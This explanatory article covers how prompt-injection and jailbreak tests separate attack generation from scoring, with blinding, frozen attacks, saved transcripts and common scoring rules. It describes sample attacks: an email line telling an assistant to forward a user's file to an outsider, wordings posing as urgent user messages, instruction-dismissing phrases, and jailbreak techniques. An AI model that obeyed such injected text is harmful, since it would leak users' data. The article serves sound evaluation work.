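# Separating attack generation from scoring in prompt-injection tests

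## What a prompt-injection test measures

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). An attacker places text in the model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of its user's or operator's. The attack is possible because the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents the software fetches all reach the model as text. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, the model has no formal way of telling instructions from data.

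Suppose a user asks an email assistant, an LLM with tools for reading and sending mail, to summarise the latest message from a conference organiser. The message contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the file travel-plan.pdf to an outside address. If the assistant opens the message in the inbox, the injection is indirect, because the hostile text is in material that the system retrieves. A direct injection comes in through the user's own input. In the simplest case, the user is the attacker and types the instruction. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a security non-profit's list of the main risks to LLM applications, also covers users who trigger the behaviour by accident. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, classify any injection inside a document that the user supplies as direct. By their definition, the organiser's email becomes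 a direct injection if the user pastes it into the chat.

Whether a sentence in a document is an attack depends on what the user wanted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line about sending a report to a certain address. The line is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user tells the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A test therefore has to keep the text together with the user's task, because the text alone doesn't determine whether it is an injection.

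Much of what researchers know about scoring comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer's usage policy forbids. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, which is more useful for measurement. A jailbreak test has to judge whether an answer is harmful. In a prompt-injection test, the action itself may be allowed, such as forwarding a travel plan, and it is harmful only because the assistant followed an attacker's instruction.

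### One email, from task to percentage

A test harness is the software that builds situations like this one, runs an AI system on them, scores the results and adds them up. In the email example, the user task is the summary. The attacker goal is for travel-plan.pdf to reach the outside address. The attack text is the wording meant to achieve that goal. The same goal allows many wordings, such as a bare request, a claim of urgency or a note dressed up as a message from the user. The generator is whatever produces the wording, such as a person, a fixed template or another model.

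A test must also specify where the attack text appears, such as in an email's subject line, body or attachment, and whether it is near the top or the end. Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections near the end of a tool's response worked best, with average success of up to 70% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. A test case consists of one user task, one attacker goal and one attack text at a stated point in the input.

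The harness then gives the case to the target, which is the model together with its prompt, tools, settings and any defence. The assistant searches the inbox, opens the message, perhaps sends an email with an attachment, and writes its answer. The harness records these actions and the final state of the mailbox. The final scorer uses that record to reach the verdict. The scorer may be a program, a person or a judge (an LLM used as a scorer). Here, a few lines of code are enough to check whether the sent folder holds a message to that address with that file attached. A separate check assesses the summary.

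The last step is the aggregate. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that the final scorer counts as successful attacks:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases and $v_i$ is 1 if the verdict on case $i$ is "success" and 0 otherwise. (Some harnesses count attacker goals instead of cases.) The scoring rule includes every step from the recorded runs to this number: the criterion for success, the scorer, any cutoff, the treatment of failed runs and the way the verdicts are added up. Even the email example leaves some of these choices open, because the assistant might forward the wrong file, misspell the address or crash halfway through.

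ASR has to be read alongside utility, because an assistant that refuses to open any mail has an ASR of zero but is useless. Utility without attack is the share of user tasks the target completes when no attack text is present. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user task with the attack text in place. Suppose that in 100 runs of the email example, the assistant only writes the summary in 40, writes the summary and forwards the file in 25, only forwards the file in 10, and does neither in 25. The ASR is 35%. Utility under attack is 65% if the harness checks only the summary, as in Zhang and colleagues' test of injected documents. It is 40% under Debenedetti and colleagues' definition, which requires a correct result with no adversarial side effects.

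Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that no defence should pass on attack success rate (ASR) alone, and that existing defences look weaker when a test also covers general usefulness and attacks adapted to the defence. ASR can also be low because the model is not very capable. Among the ten models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, Command-R+ had the lowest ASR, 0.95%, but it completed only 25% of user tasks when there was no attack. They observe that weak models often fail to achieve the attacker's goal even when they try to follow the injected instructions.

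### Two designs that later tests built on

The division of a test case into parts goes back to Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. They start from an application with a target task, which consists of an instruction $s^t$ and some data $x^t$. A hiring tool, for instance, has an instruction to check applicants' experience and a résumé as data. The attacker chooses an injected task with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. An attack is then a function $\mathcal{A}$ that builds compromised data out of these pieces:

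$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The application sends the model $s^t$ followed by $\tilde{x}$, and the attack succeeds if the model does the injected task instead of the target task. In this notation, two attacks can share the same tasks and differ only in $\mathcal{A}$. The simplest of the five attacks in the study appends the injected task to the data. Three others add a separating character, a phrase dismissing the earlier instructions, or a fake answer to the target task, and the fifth combines all of these. Cui and colleagues restate the scheme as a target task, an injected task and an attack instruction, which is the text that gets the model to prioritize the injected task.

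Liu and colleagues used seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, each as both target and injected task, which gives 49 combinations. Two of their precautions apply to any test of this kind. When both tasks were spam detection, "non-spam" could be the correct answer to either, so they picked pairs of examples with different correct labels. And since a model may follow the injected instruction but do the task badly, they reported two scores. The first measures how well the model performs the injected task under attack, and the second measures how closely its response matches the one it gives when it receives that task directly. For the combined attack, the first score averaged 0.62 and the second 0.78 across ten models and all 49 combinations, so part of what looked like resistance in the first score was lack of skill at the injected task.

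These tests involved only text input and text output. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating injection defences, sorts existing benchmarks into general LLM tasks, such as the work of Liu and colleagues, and agent scenarios, such as AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo around four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state (the emails, the balances, the bookings) and tools that read and change it. Every user task has a utility function that checks whether the agent solved it, and every attacker goal has a security function that checks whether the attacker achieved it. Both functions are ordinary code that can inspect the model's output and the environment before and after the run. They avoided an LLM evaluator because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the evaluator too.

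Within each environment the harness crosses all user tasks with all attacker goals. In the first version that meant

$$40\times 6 + 21\times 5 + 20\times 7 + 16\times 9 = 629$$

test cases, for workspace, Slack, travel and banking in that order. To add an attack, a researcher writes a function that takes the goal and returns a text for each placeholder in the environment. The check stays with the goal, so a new attack comes under the same security functions as the old ones.

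AgentDojo is still in regular use in 2026 and has grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs of user task and attacker goal. The sets that Chang and colleagues annotated total 949, including 560 from the workspace environment, so an overall ASR from 2024 and one from 2026 may not cover the same cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports on 13 models from six providers across all four environments, with every model scored the same way. Zhang and colleagues used version 1.2.1 to test a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They ran ten models on 130 such pairs with seven attack templates, which gave 910 trials per model with the untrusted text left as text and 910 with it turned into an image.

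### Four kinds of comparison

Researchers seldom run a harness for the sake of one percentage. They want to know whether something makes a difference, and a hypothesis, in the sense that matters here, is a claim about the difference between two conditions:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{condition 1}) - \text{ASR}(\text{condition 0})$$

The original AgentDojo experiments contain all four of the usual kinds.

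The first comparison runs different attacks against the same target. Against GPT-4o, three older wordings succeeded in 3.7% to 5.7% of cases. The paper's own wording, which poses as an important message from the user, did far better, but the paper reports two success rates for what it describes as the same attack on the same model: 57.7% in its table of attacks and 47.7% in its table of models. The lower figure fits the rest of the paper better, because the paper says that choosing the best of the four wordings for each task added another 10%, and it lists that best-of-four attack at 57.6%.

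In the second kind, the attack stays the same and the model changes. Under the important-message attack, the ASR was 11.3% for Claude 3 Opus, 33.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47.7% for GPT-4o.

The third compares a defence with no defence. One of the defences was a tool filter, which has the agent pick the tools the user task needs, and give up the rest, before it reads any untrusted data. The filter lowered GPT-4o's ASR to 7.5%. In the email example, a summary requires only tools for reading, so the assistant has no way to send anything when it reads the hostile sentence. The filter fails when the user task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases.

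The last kind of comparison is between attacks with and without one feature. Debenedetti and colleagues varied whether the attack text addressed the user and the model by name. The ASR was 45.8% with neither name and 47.7% with both names correct, but it fell to 23.2% with the wrong user name. Cui and colleagues took this kind of comparison furthest, crossing 37 target tasks, 185 injected tasks and 21 attack instructions to produce 143,745 queries. They could then compare two groups within one component while averaging over the other two components. On Llama 3, the ASR was 32.0% for target tasks from real applications and 11.9% for those from research datasets.

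### What a single rate depends on

An ASR depends on the target, the attacks and the scoring rule, and a change in any of them can change the ASR. Each of these comparisons, however, attributes a difference in ASR to a single cause.

A prompt-injection test targets the system prompt as well as the model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under the default system prompt, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero in the reported trials. They found in the logs that the model often held back on financial requests that lacked detail, so they switched to a prompt stating that the agent had enough information to act. With that prompt and the seven fixed templates, the ASR was 1.5%.

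The attacks had a much larger effect. On a banking subset, the same model's ASR was 97.6% when automated search and paid human experts developed the attack text. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the attackers' skill, but the earlier figure is not enough to call the model safe. Chang and colleagues got a smaller shift by rewriting test cases. Without an added defence, GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 of the AgentDojo cases they had selected but failed on 17.5% of the variants they generated from those cases.

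Changing the scoring rule can change the attack success rate (ASR) without any new runs. Zhang and colleagues scored their fixed-template runs under two criteria. The strict criterion required the attacker's exact outcome, and the relaxed one also counted attempts with wrong or incomplete details, such as a transfer to a mistyped account. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read untrusted content as text, the ASR was 90.0% under the strict criterion and 95.4% under the relaxed one.

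Measuring a defence's effect requires using the same model, attacks and scoring rule with and without the defence. With both runs scored by the strict criterion, turning text into images lowered the attack success rate on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 90.0% to 49.2%, a drop of 40.8 points. Scoring the text runs by the relaxed criterion and the image runs by the strict one would have shown a drop of 46.2 points, with the extra 5.4 due only to the different criteria.

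## How attack generation and scoring are kept apart

A generator and a scorer both need some notion of what counts as a successful attack, so one program can do both jobs. It writes an attack, runs the target, checks whether the attack worked, and tries another wording if it didn't. This is a reasonable way to find attacks but a poor way to measure them, because the program keeps every attack that its own scorer marked as a success, even by mistake. If the scorer in the email example counts any message that mentions travel-plan.pdf, the program will keep wordings that get the assistant to mention the file. The attack success rate (ASR) will then be high even if the file never leaves the mailbox.

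A separated harness divides the work into stages and saves the output of each one before the next begins:

```
attacks = generate(development goals, construction model, feedback scorer)
freeze(attacks)              # identifier, version and hash for each text

for each condition:          # its target, defence and attack set
    for each test case:
        start a clean environment
        run the target
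        save the full transcript and the final state

for each saved run, in random order and without its labels:
    verdict = final_scorer(user task, attacker goal, transcript, final state)

put the labels back
compute the ASR of each condition, then the differences
```

The attack generator may be a person with a list of templates, or a program that runs a target many times and revises its attack after each failure. *AutoPI* (2026), an automated attack system for LLM agents, gets feedback for these revisions through a small adapter that places an attack text in the benchmark, runs the target once, and returns the transcript and a verdict. In a separated harness, these trial verdicts are used only to generate attacks, and the final scorer evaluates the resulting attacks without relying on them.

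Freezing the attacks means that nobody edits them afterwards. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Without a hash, a researcher who corrects a typo halfway through the runs can end up with two slightly different attacks under one name. Adaptive attacks have to change with the defence they face, so the harness freezes a separate set of them for each defence.

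Each run needs a clean environment because changes the agent makes would otherwise carry over. For example, an email sent in one run would still be in the sent folder when the scorer checks the next. Every run should also use the same agent software. *MetaPI* (2026), a system for turning existing agent benchmarks into prompt-injection tests, uses one agent loop for every benchmark and defence. It runs each task once without an attack and stores the result under the full agent configuration, so an attack-free result from one set of settings can't be reused for another.

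### What passes from stage to stage

| Hand-over | Passes on | Stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Generator to frozen attack set | Attack text, attacker goal, user task, point of insertion | Feedback scorer's verdicts, discarded drafts |
| Attack set to target | User task, environment with the attack text in place | Attacker goal as a labelled field, success check |
| Saved run to final scorer | User task, attacker goal, transcript, final state | Names of the attack, model and defence; the hypothesis; earlier verdicts |
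| Final scorer to aggregation | Run number, verdict, any scoring error | Nothing: the labels rejoin the verdicts here |

Information withheld from later stages still belongs in the archive. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, comes with internal records of each attack's origin, settings, code and validation results. A later stage should receive such records only if it needs them.

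*CoDeL* (2026), a defence developed against an evolving attacker, includes a set of frozen attacks with separate fields for running and scoring each case. To run a case, the harness needs the user task, the tool whose output carries the attack, and the attack text. To score it, the harness needs the attacker's goal and the harmful tool call that counts as success. Another field names the technique that disguises the attack, which is useful for analysis but isn't needed to determine whether the agent made the harmful call.

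The final scorer needs to know the attacker's goal and what happened, but not the name of the attack, which can bias how unclear cases are scored. Suppose two attacks each clearly succeed in 30 of 100 runs and leave another 10 unclear, perhaps because the assistant drafted an email but never sent it. A scorer who knows which attack is new, and expects it to do better, might count 8 of its unclear runs as successes and only 4 of the other attack's. The attack success rates would then be 38% and 34%, and the difference would come entirely from how the scorer judged the unclear runs.

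Blinding is easy when the scorer is a few lines of code that check the sent folder. Judges are harder to blind, and researchers have given them different inputs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for automated jailbreak attacks, lists one GPT-4 judge that received the attack prompt, the response and a description of the harmful behaviour. Two other judges received the prompt and the response but no description, so they had to work out the goal from a prompt that may have been written to disguise it. HarmBench's own classifier receives the response and the description, but no attack text.

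With an indirect injection, a complete transcript contains the attack text and can also reveal the experimental condition. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that replaces suspicious text with a fixed placeholder in *INFUSE*, a benchmark for command-line agents. Anyone who reads the agent's inputs can tell which runs had that defence. A harness can remove the inputs and show the judge only the agent's reasoning and actions, but the judge may then be unable to tell why the agent did something odd.

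### Building an attack and measuring it

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, have a notation that makes the separation explicit. They write about jailbreaks, typically made by rewriting a harmful request. The target system is $L$, the set of harmful requests is $D$ and the judge is $J$. A jailbreaking method is a process that builds a set of transformations:

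$$\mathcal{T}: (L_0, D_0, J_0) \mapsto \{\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_K\}$$

Here $L_0$ is the construction system, on which the method develops its attacks. $D_0$ is the set of construction prompts, and $J_0$ is the construction judge. Each transformation $\tau$ turns a request $P$ into an attack prompt $\tau(P)$. With one attack and one response for each of $n$ requests, the measurement is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\, P_i\big)$$

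Each of $L_0$, $D_0$ and $J_0$ may match its counterpart in the measurement or differ from it. The attack is direct if $L_0 = L$ and a transfer attack otherwise. The judge in the formula receives the response and the original request $P_i$, but not the rewritten prompt. Using the formula for prompt injection requires $P_i$ to include both the user task and the attacker goal, and the response to be the whole record of what the agent did.

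In one optional type of attack in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, generation and scoring use different models and different criteria. They add to a plain attack text a string of characters produced by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that adjusts the string to make a chosen reply more probable. The search is guided only by the probability that Llama 3 8B Instruct replies with a stock sentence of agreement, not by a judge. The final measurement uses other models and checks whether the agent acted on the injected instruction.

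HarmBench was an early version of the same separation for jailbreaks. The attack method generates test cases from descriptions of harmful behaviours, the target responds to them, and a classifier evaluates the responses. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the response length at 512 tokens (word fragments) because they found length could change the ASR by up to 30% under older metrics that searched for particular phrases. They also barred attack developers from optimising against the test classifier, but methods that need a scorer during their search can use a separate validation classifier.

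How much protection does a second classifier give? Mazeika and colleagues started from a different base model but trained the validation classifier on half of the test classifier's training examples. When they compared both with human labels, the validation classifier made 51 errors and the test classifier made 41, of which 26 were on the same responses. They concluded that the two were distinct enough. The human-labelled set had 600 examples, though, and two classifiers that erred independently would share only about four errors. About half of the responses that fooled the validation classifier also fooled the test classifier, so an attack that exploits mistakes in the former has a fair chance of carrying them into the final result. (The 26 include harmful responses that both classifiers missed, which are no help to an attacker.)

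Chouldechova and colleagues examined a similar arrangement in Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak method by Huang and colleagues. The method collects 392 responses to each request under 49 settings. One classifier picks the response that looks most harmful, and another decides whether that response counts as a success. Huang and colleagues trained both classifiers in the same way, on different examples from the same distribution. In new experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the ASR was only modestly lower when the first classifier picked the response than when the final judge did both steps. This small difference could mean that both classifiers were accurate or that they made the same mistakes, and the ASR alone isn't enough to tell which.

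### Runs first, verdicts afterwards

Nguyen and colleagues run the attacks first and score them afterward. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, including debugging and system deployment, and 56 attack scenarios. For each compatible combination of model, task and attack, they start a fresh Docker container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) and plant the attack text in it. The agent then works until it finishes or reaches its limit on turns or cost. Software around the agent logs every action and all the text that comes back.

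Scoring starts after the agent stops. Before the harness discards the container, scripts check it for concrete effects, such as a changed credentials file. GPT-4o-mini then judges the stored log. Its prompt includes the legitimate task, the attacker's goal, and the agent's reasoning and actions. The prompt omits the record's key, which lists the model, task, attack, random seed and defence. The judge is still not fully blinded, because the agent's reasoning may quote the attack or mention the defence.

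The design pairs attacked runs with benign ones. It includes 26,220 attacked runs without a defence, from 19 models, and 720 benign runs, from 18 of those models. According to the judge, GPT-4o-mini completed 62.6% of its tasks under attack. The same model completed only 77.5% of tasks in benign runs, so the injections don't account for all of its failures under attack.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods for detecting prompt injection from a model's internal activity. They wanted to know whether each method responds more strongly to attacks that succeed or to attacks that fail. Some of these methods involve choices, such as which layer of the model to read, and the researchers had to make those choices without seeing the success labels. Otherwise, a detector might have tracked success only because they had tuned it to.

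The researchers kept two sets of files. The manifests (lists of test cases) given to the detectors left out the target's responses, the judge's outputs and the success labels. The researchers froze the detectors' scores before joining them to the outcomes. They also recorded the exact model revisions and hashes of the inputs and prompts, and they checked the manifests' hashes before adding up any results.

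The main finding depends on that order. The study reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. On a Qwen3.6 model, the detector Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves from the user's task to the untrusted text, had an AUROC of 0.949 for successful attacks and 0.691 for failed ones. PIShield, which learns to recognise injections, did better on failed attacks (0.898) than on successful ones (0.637). Neither detector had access to the success labels, so tuning to those labels can't explain the contrast.

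The detectors' scores did not depend on whether an attack succeeded, but outcomes still influenced which attacks were scored, and the manifests did nothing to prevent this. Gupta and Tembey deliberately replaced some failed attacks with reworded versions that had succeeded, which raised the number of successes on a Gemma 4 model from 335 to 569 out of 2,000.

### Separate code, data, models and people

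Keeping attack generation and scoring in separate code, as in AgentDojo, prevents a change to the attack from altering the check. But if both modules call the same judge with the same prompt, the generator can exploit the judge's mistakes just as it could in a single program.

Developing attacks on separate data prevents developers from fitting them to the goals in the test. An attack tuned on the test goals could have a high ASR and still do badly on other goals. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses about 15 development prompts to compare settings for each attack and excludes these prompts from the results.

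Using separate models for the search and the final score makes it harder for an attack to exploit one model's errors, although the shared errors in HarmBench show that it doesn't rule this out. Using the target model to generate attacks or score results also creates a conflict, because the model may be unusually vulnerable to attacks developed on it and may score its own output leniently. Version 1.1 of the MLCommons benchmark is due to check every candidate system against a list of the models used for attack generation and evaluation, comparing the underlying checkpoints because the same model can be available under several names. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as both the judge and one of the 19 models under test. To examine the effect of this overlap, they had judges from two other model families score a sample of runs.

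Different people should write and score attacks, because someone who wrote an attack knows what it was supposed to do and may count a near miss as a success. Seeing earlier verdicts can also influence scorers. When Nguyen and colleagues had three annotators label 219 runs, they hid all of the judge's outputs and used a program to check the files for leaked labels. The annotators did see the injected instruction.

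The same concern applies to models that review each other's work. Gupta and Tembey had GPT-5.6-luna judge every response twice, with different instructions each time, and sent disputed or uncertain cases to a further round, which settled 645 of the 4,000 baseline cases. The adjudicator in that round received both earlier judgments along with the case. Although it was instructed to decide the case directly, its verdict isn't independent in the way the annotators' labels were.

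### Why a harness should keep transcripts

Suppose a harness saved only the verdicts from 100 runs of the email example, with 35 successes and 65 failures. A reviewer then argues that the attack should also count as successful if the assistant sends the file to a misspelt address. The verdicts don't show which of the 65 failures involved a misspelt address, so the ASR under the new criterion could be anywhere from 35% to 100%. With the transcripts, the reviewer could apply the new criterion to the old runs in every condition of the comparison.

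Without stored runs, researchers have to run everything again, which isn't always possible. Nguyen and colleagues have no benign runs for Claude 3 Haiku because the provider retired the model before they ran any. For the runs they did store, they could use three judges to score the same 2,996 transcripts without running any agent again. Storage was not much of an obstacle, since the raw logs of an earlier release, with 38,637 attacked runs and 680 benign ones, took up about 12 gigabytes, or roughly 0.3 megabytes per run.

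A partial log limits later rescoring. If a harness collects 392 responses and saves only the one its feedback scorer selected, a new judge can reassess that response but can't redo the selection. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that errors in aggregation and scoring are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the logs are very detailed. They ran their own experiments because the logged data they had was not enough for a new analysis.

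With agents, even a full transcript may not be enough for scoring. If the agent installs a package, the installer may change files that don't appear in any command in the transcript. A script can find those changes while the container still exists. After the harness deletes the container, a new check on the files requires a saved copy of the final state or another run.

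## Why competing hypotheses need the same scoring rule

With stored transcripts, a harness can score every condition of a comparison by the same rule. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. A comparison credits the difference between two attack success rates (ASRs) to the condition that changed, such as the attack, the model or the defence.
2. An ASR depends on the scoring rule as well as on the runs, so the same runs can have different ASRs under different rules.
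3. If the rule changes along with the condition, the difference between the ASRs includes both effects, and the two ASRs alone are not enough to separate them.

It follows that two ASRs from different rules can't support a claim about the condition without further evidence about the rules. To see why, let $\text{ASR}_c(r)$ be the ASR of condition $c$ under rule $r$. Then

$$\text{ASR}_1(r_1)-\text{ASR}_0(r_0)=\big[\text{ASR}_1(r_1)-\text{ASR}_0(r_1)\big]+\big[\text{ASR}_0(r_1)-\text{ASR}_0(r_0)\big]$$

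The first bracket is the effect of the condition, and the second is the effect of the rule. Both contain $\text{ASR}_0(r_1)$, the attack success rate for condition 0 under condition 1's rule. That number is missing if each condition was scored only by its own rule. Zhang and colleagues had it in their test of images as a defence because they scored the text runs by both rules.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken an invalid comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients would not fix that trial, because the two rates measure different things. For a comparison of ASRs to be meaningful, they require "conceptual coherence", meaning that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and "measurement validity", meaning that each ASR accurately measures its quantity.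 Changing the scoring rule can violate either requirement. If one rule counts attempted transfers and the other counts only completed ones, the ASRs measure different things, and a more accurate scorer would not help. If both scorers use the same criterion but one makes more mistakes, the ASRs measure the same thing with different errors.

### What scoring errors do to a difference

The effect of scoring errors is easy to work out when the criterion stays the same. Suppose a test has $N$ cases and a true success rate of $a$. There are then $aN$ real successes, and the scorer marks a share of them, its true positive rate (TPR), as successes. It also marks a share of the $(1-a)N$ real failures, its false positive rate (FPR), as successes. Adding the two groups and dividing by $N$ gives the expected ASR:

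$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula for jailbreak judges, but nothing in the derivation is specific to jailbreaks. If two conditions have true rates $a_1$ and $a_0$ and the scorer has the same error rates on both, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}_1-\text{ASR}_0]=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times(a_1-a_0)$$

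A perfect scorer has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the expected difference equals the true one. A scorer that flips a coin has equal TPR and FPR, so the expected difference is zero whatever the attacks did. Anything between the two shrinks the gap but keeps its sign. An imperfect scorer can therefore still rank two attacks correctly, as long as its errors are equally common on both. (Sharing a scorer doesn't guarantee that.)

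Suppose that attack A has a true success rate of 30% and attack B has one of 20%. A strict scorer misses many successes but rarely counts a failure as a success, and a lenient scorer does the opposite.

| | True rate | Strict scorer (TPR 0.70, FPR 0.01) | Lenient scorer (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.300 | 0.217 | 0.355 |
| Attack B | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.270 |
| A minus B | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.085 |

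A has a higher expected ASR than B when either scorer is used for both attacks. But if the strict scorer is used for A and the lenient one for B, the expected ASRs are 21.7% for A and 27.0% for B, so B appears stronger. A would need a true success rate of nearly 38% to match the expected ASR of B, whose true rate is 20%. Swapping the scorers inflates A's lead to 20.7 points, about twice the real one.

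Running more cases makes this worse. With 1,000 independent cases per attack, B's false lead of 5.3 points would be about 2.8 standard errors from zero and would count as statistically significant in an ordinary test. The error comes from the scorers, so it does not shrink as the sample grows, and the test accounts only for chance variation in the runs.

False positives especially distort measurements of low true rates, because nearly all the cases are failed attacks that a scorer might count as successes. If a defence stops every attack, the lenient scorer would give it an expected ASR of 10%. If the undefended system has a true rate of 10%, the strict scorer would give it an expected ASR of 7.9%. Comparing these two results would suggest that the perfect defence made the system slightly easier to attack.

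### Scorers that are strict on some attacks and lenient on others

Mismatched rules are harmless in one situation. If every success under the strict rule is also a success under the lenient rule, and A's ASR under the strict rule is higher than B's under the lenient one, then A is ahead under both rules. This follows because relaxing the rule cannot lower A's ASR and tightening it cannot raise B's. A researcher who has only the two published figures can draw this conclusion.

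Scorers in actual use don't always nest like this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreak attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and applied three scoring procedures. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second procedure uses a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. In the third, a Qwen3 model follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a method that rates how specific and convincing a response is. These are the average ASRs for three of the attacks, with the average of all eight in the last row:

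| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Whether the classifier is stricter than the Qwen3 judge depends on the attack, although the last row alone makes it look slightly stricter. For DeepInception, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the judge found 56. For translation, the classifier found 94 and the judge only 4, so no single adjustment would make the two scorers' results comparable.

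A common scoring rule is necessary, but researchers still have to choose a good one. In the table, translation scores 34 points higher than persuasive rewording under keyword matching but 50 points lower under the Qwen3 judge, though each comparison uses one procedure throughout. The responses are evidence against keyword matching. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues read 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a response passes the keyword test because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't answer the request.

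The size of these differences is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The attacks had unequal attempt budgets, and when an attack produced several responses, the three procedures chose among them differently. The percentages therefore compare whole procedures, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

Two scorers can give different ASRs for the same set of responses, and which ASR is higher can depend on how often the attacks succeed. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators against human labels. One of its two datasets has 330 responses that were not outright refusals, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one, had an accuracy of 95.2% and an FPR of 3.9%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict,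 had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of the responses it marked as successful were not.

Combined with the other scores that Mu reports, these figures imply that JADES found 67 of the 73 real successes and added 10 false ones, while the JailbreakBench judge found 55 and added 30. The resulting ASRs are close, at 23.3% and 25.8%, because the JailbreakBench judge's false positives more than offset the successes it missed. If the same error rates applied to other attacks, the formula would give 8.3% for JADES and 14.9% for the JailbreakBench judge at a true rate of 5%, and 56.6% and 49.9% at a true rate of 60%. The JailbreakBench judge would report the higher ASR until the true rate reached about 32%, after which JADES would. A researcher who checked the two judges on this dataset alone might conclude that they were interchangeable.

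### How rules diverge unnoticed

Researchers can easily score two attacks by different rules by accident when they compare a new result with a baseline from an earlier paper. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* could not always reproduce the attack success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks, partly because success had no standard definition. Depending on the paper, an attack succeeds if the model doesn't refuse, if it makes a substantive attempt to respond, or if its response achieves the harmful purpose. A new attack scored by the last definition is at a disadvantage against an old one scored by the first.

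Chouldechova and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and counted a request as a success if any response passed. The ASR was 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had a reported ASR of 88% on the same model. The five-point gap may not measure what the jailbreak adds to simple repetition, because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues declined to compare the numbers directly for this reason, although they expected the two judges to agree on most responses. They treated the result as a reason to doubt that sophisticated jailbreaks do much better than repetition, and the evidence supports little more than that.

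Cutoffs are harder to spot than a change of judge. The published StrongREJECT method first checks for a refusal, which scores zero. It then rates specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5 and puts them on a common scale:

$$z=\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues count a response as a success if $z$ is above 0.5, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7. A response rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails. With a cutoff of 0.25, any pair of ratings that adds up to 5 or more is enough. If a researcher uses the 0.5 cutoff for one model but 0.25 for another whose answers tend to be brief, the second model's ASR will include middling answers that would count as failures for the first. Readers couldn't detect this from a report that names only the judge.

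The arithmetic can differ too. The thesis behind that study gives the same score range and cutoff, but its equation omits the rescaling step. If someone rescaled by dividing the sum of the two ratings by 10, a response rated 3 and 3 would score 0.6 and count as a success. "StrongREJECT criteria, threshold 0.5" would accurately describe both versions.

Software can also assign different scorers by default. In garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner for LLM weaknesses, attack modules are called probes and scorers are called detectors. In its default mode, each probe's settings determine which detectors run. A probe has a primary detector and may have extended ones, which run only if the user turns them on, so two people can run the same probe with different sets of detectors.

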